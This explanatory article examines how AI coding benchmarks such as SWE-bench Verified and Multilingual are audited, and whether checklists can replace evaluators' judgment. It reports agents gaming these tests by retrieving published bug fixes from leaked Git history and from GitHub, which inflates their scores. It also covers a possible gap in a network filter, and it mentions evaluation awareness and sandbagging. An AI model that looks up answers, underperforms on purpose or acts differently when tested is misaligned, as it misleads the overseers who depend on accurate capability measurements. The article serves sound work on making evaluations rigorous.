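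**Deciding how far a claim may go.** When evaluators use results to support claims about real-world effects, the Network wants "justifications and uncertainties" to be "laid out explicitly". An assessor can check that a report contains a justification, but has to judge whether it is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests the repair of simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A developer could state this openly and still argue that the skill carries over to a company's private code, and two readers might reasonably disagree about whether it does.

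More evidence can narrow such a disagreement. METR (2026) asked software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. METR included the original human fixes for comparison, which is important because strict maintainers may reject some of those too. The study is good evidence that a passing patch isn't necessarily ready to use. The value of a rejected patch remains unclear, since a maintainer may reject a working fix over its style, and an agent could often revise it after feedback.

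The intended claim also determines what counts as cheating. If the claim is that an agent can get a known bug fixed with the tools a programmer has, looking up the published fix is a sensible method, and Opus 4.8's 87.1% is the relevant score. If the claim is that the agent can work out a repair for a bug nobody has fixed, 73.0% is a closer measure. Jain wants testers to decide which behaviour they are measuring and to design the harness around it. A checklist written without knowledge of the evaluator's purpose can't settle that decision.

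### Will rules replace more of the judgment?

Some evaluators expect less to be left to judgment as each new failure leads to a new rule. With the leak in the Git history, for example, the SWE-bench team relied on its belief that its code had removed later changes. An assessor can now run one command in each environment to check whether it did. Cursor went further and wrote a procedure that prevents the leak. It deletes the project's history before the agent starts, creates a new history with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks all network access except to an approved list of sites that distribute software packages.

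The checklist is presented as incomplete, and the project's website invites others to apply it to more benchmarks, contribute exploits and repairs, and comment on the items. Other benchmark builders are making similar repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro with controls against reward hacking.

Guidance now also addresses older complaints. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* argued that evaluations were then "much more an art than a science", partly because trivial changes in format could alter a score. It cited a finding that changing the brackets around the answer options, or adding a space, could shift accuracy by about 5 percentage points. NIST's draft now warns evaluators about prompt format.

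Automation strengthens the case for rules, because a rule is of little use if nobody has time to apply it. Cursor's automated auditor checked 731 long transcripts without access to which runs had passed. Members of the SWE-bench team said they were building a website where anyone could search transcripts and use language models to look for cheating. People still have to define what such a tool should look for.

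The opposing argument is that models find new shortcuts as fast as evaluators write rules against old ones. In a single investigation, after Poolside had cleaned the local history, agents looked for the project on GitHub and took the fix from there. Even Cursor's strict setup may leave a gap. The approved sites distribute software packages, so unless the network filter also restricts versions, an agent repairing Django could in principle download a later release and read the corrected code. Jain describes the filter as a best effort.

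The most worrying evidence is that the problem has grown with the ability of the models. Cursor compared ordinary and strict scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains bugs from projects in several programming languages:

| Model, at maximum effort | Ordinary setup | Strict setup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

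From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by 14.8 points and the strict score by 6.0. About 60% of the apparent progress disappeared when the agents couldn't look up the fixes. An evaluator who checked the ordinary setup with Opus 4.6 would have correctly concluded that open access made almost no difference. A completed checklist can become out of date when newer models are tested, even if nobody has changed the benchmark.

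The trend doesn't always hold. In the same study, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had gaps of 3.8 and 3.4 points at their highest tested settings, so the newer model looked up no more than the older one. How a company trains its models seems to matter as well as how capable they are.

People who favour more rules make a strong argument that the new shortcuts were examples of a familiar kind of failure. Git history, GitHub and a copied web page with the hidden tests are all places where an agent can find the answer. A rule that blocks all connections except a short approved list covers most such places, including ones nobody has thought of, so it works better than a growing list of forbidden tricks.

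This reply works for coding tasks that an agent can do offline. It doesn't help with BrowseComp, where the web is part of the test. Even a simple rule can fail in practice. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic review that found, in 141,006 evaluation runs, three incidents in which Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did.

The reply also doesn't cover behaviour that leaves no obvious trace. Jain expects models that recognise a test to change their behaviour in subtler ways, which testers can't prevent by sealing off the history or the network. A rule can forbid access to a file, but no one has a comparable rule to stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. This difficulty shows in the coverage table, where four of the six columns have a dash for evaluation awareness and sandbagging.

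Written guidance also takes time to agree on. The guide from NAAIMES (2026) leaves out agentic evaluations. When it was completed in July 2026, members were meeting in Seoul and, according to AISI, still raising open questions about these evaluations. By then, companies had been reporting results on agentic benchmarks for years.

Another objection to checklists is that filling them in can replace thinking. SWE-bench Verified may be an example, since it scored 100% for task validity despite the leaked fixes and unfair tests. The assessors were looking for faults and found serious ones elsewhere, so they were hardly careless. But a reader who saw only the 100% would have had less reason to inspect one of the environments.

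Supporters of checklists can answer that the item should require evidence instead of a reason. For T.5, the assessor could attach the output of `git log --all` and a record of the blocked attempts to reach GitHub. For T.8, they could attach a solution by someone who hadn't seen the original fix. This would have caught both faults, and others could check the attachments. But writing the solutions could take a long time. If each took four hours on average, 500 would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and most of that time would be spent on tasks that turned out to be sound. An evaluator could start with a random sample, but would have to decide how large it should be.

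Reiter (2026), a computer scientist who has long studied how to evaluate computer-written text, argues that researchers already know how to evaluate rigorously and that the real obstacle is a research culture that tolerates poor experiments. A good deal of evidence supports this. For example, few of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests. A better checklist would change little if reviewers and customers continued to accept results without such tests.

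His explanation fits the Git leak less well. The SWE-bench team knew agents shouldn't see the later history, wrote code to remove it and read many transcripts. A stricter culture might have led someone to test the code more thoroughly, but the team wasn't indifferent to the problem. It made an ordinary programming mistake, which stayed hidden until models became capable enough to exploit it.
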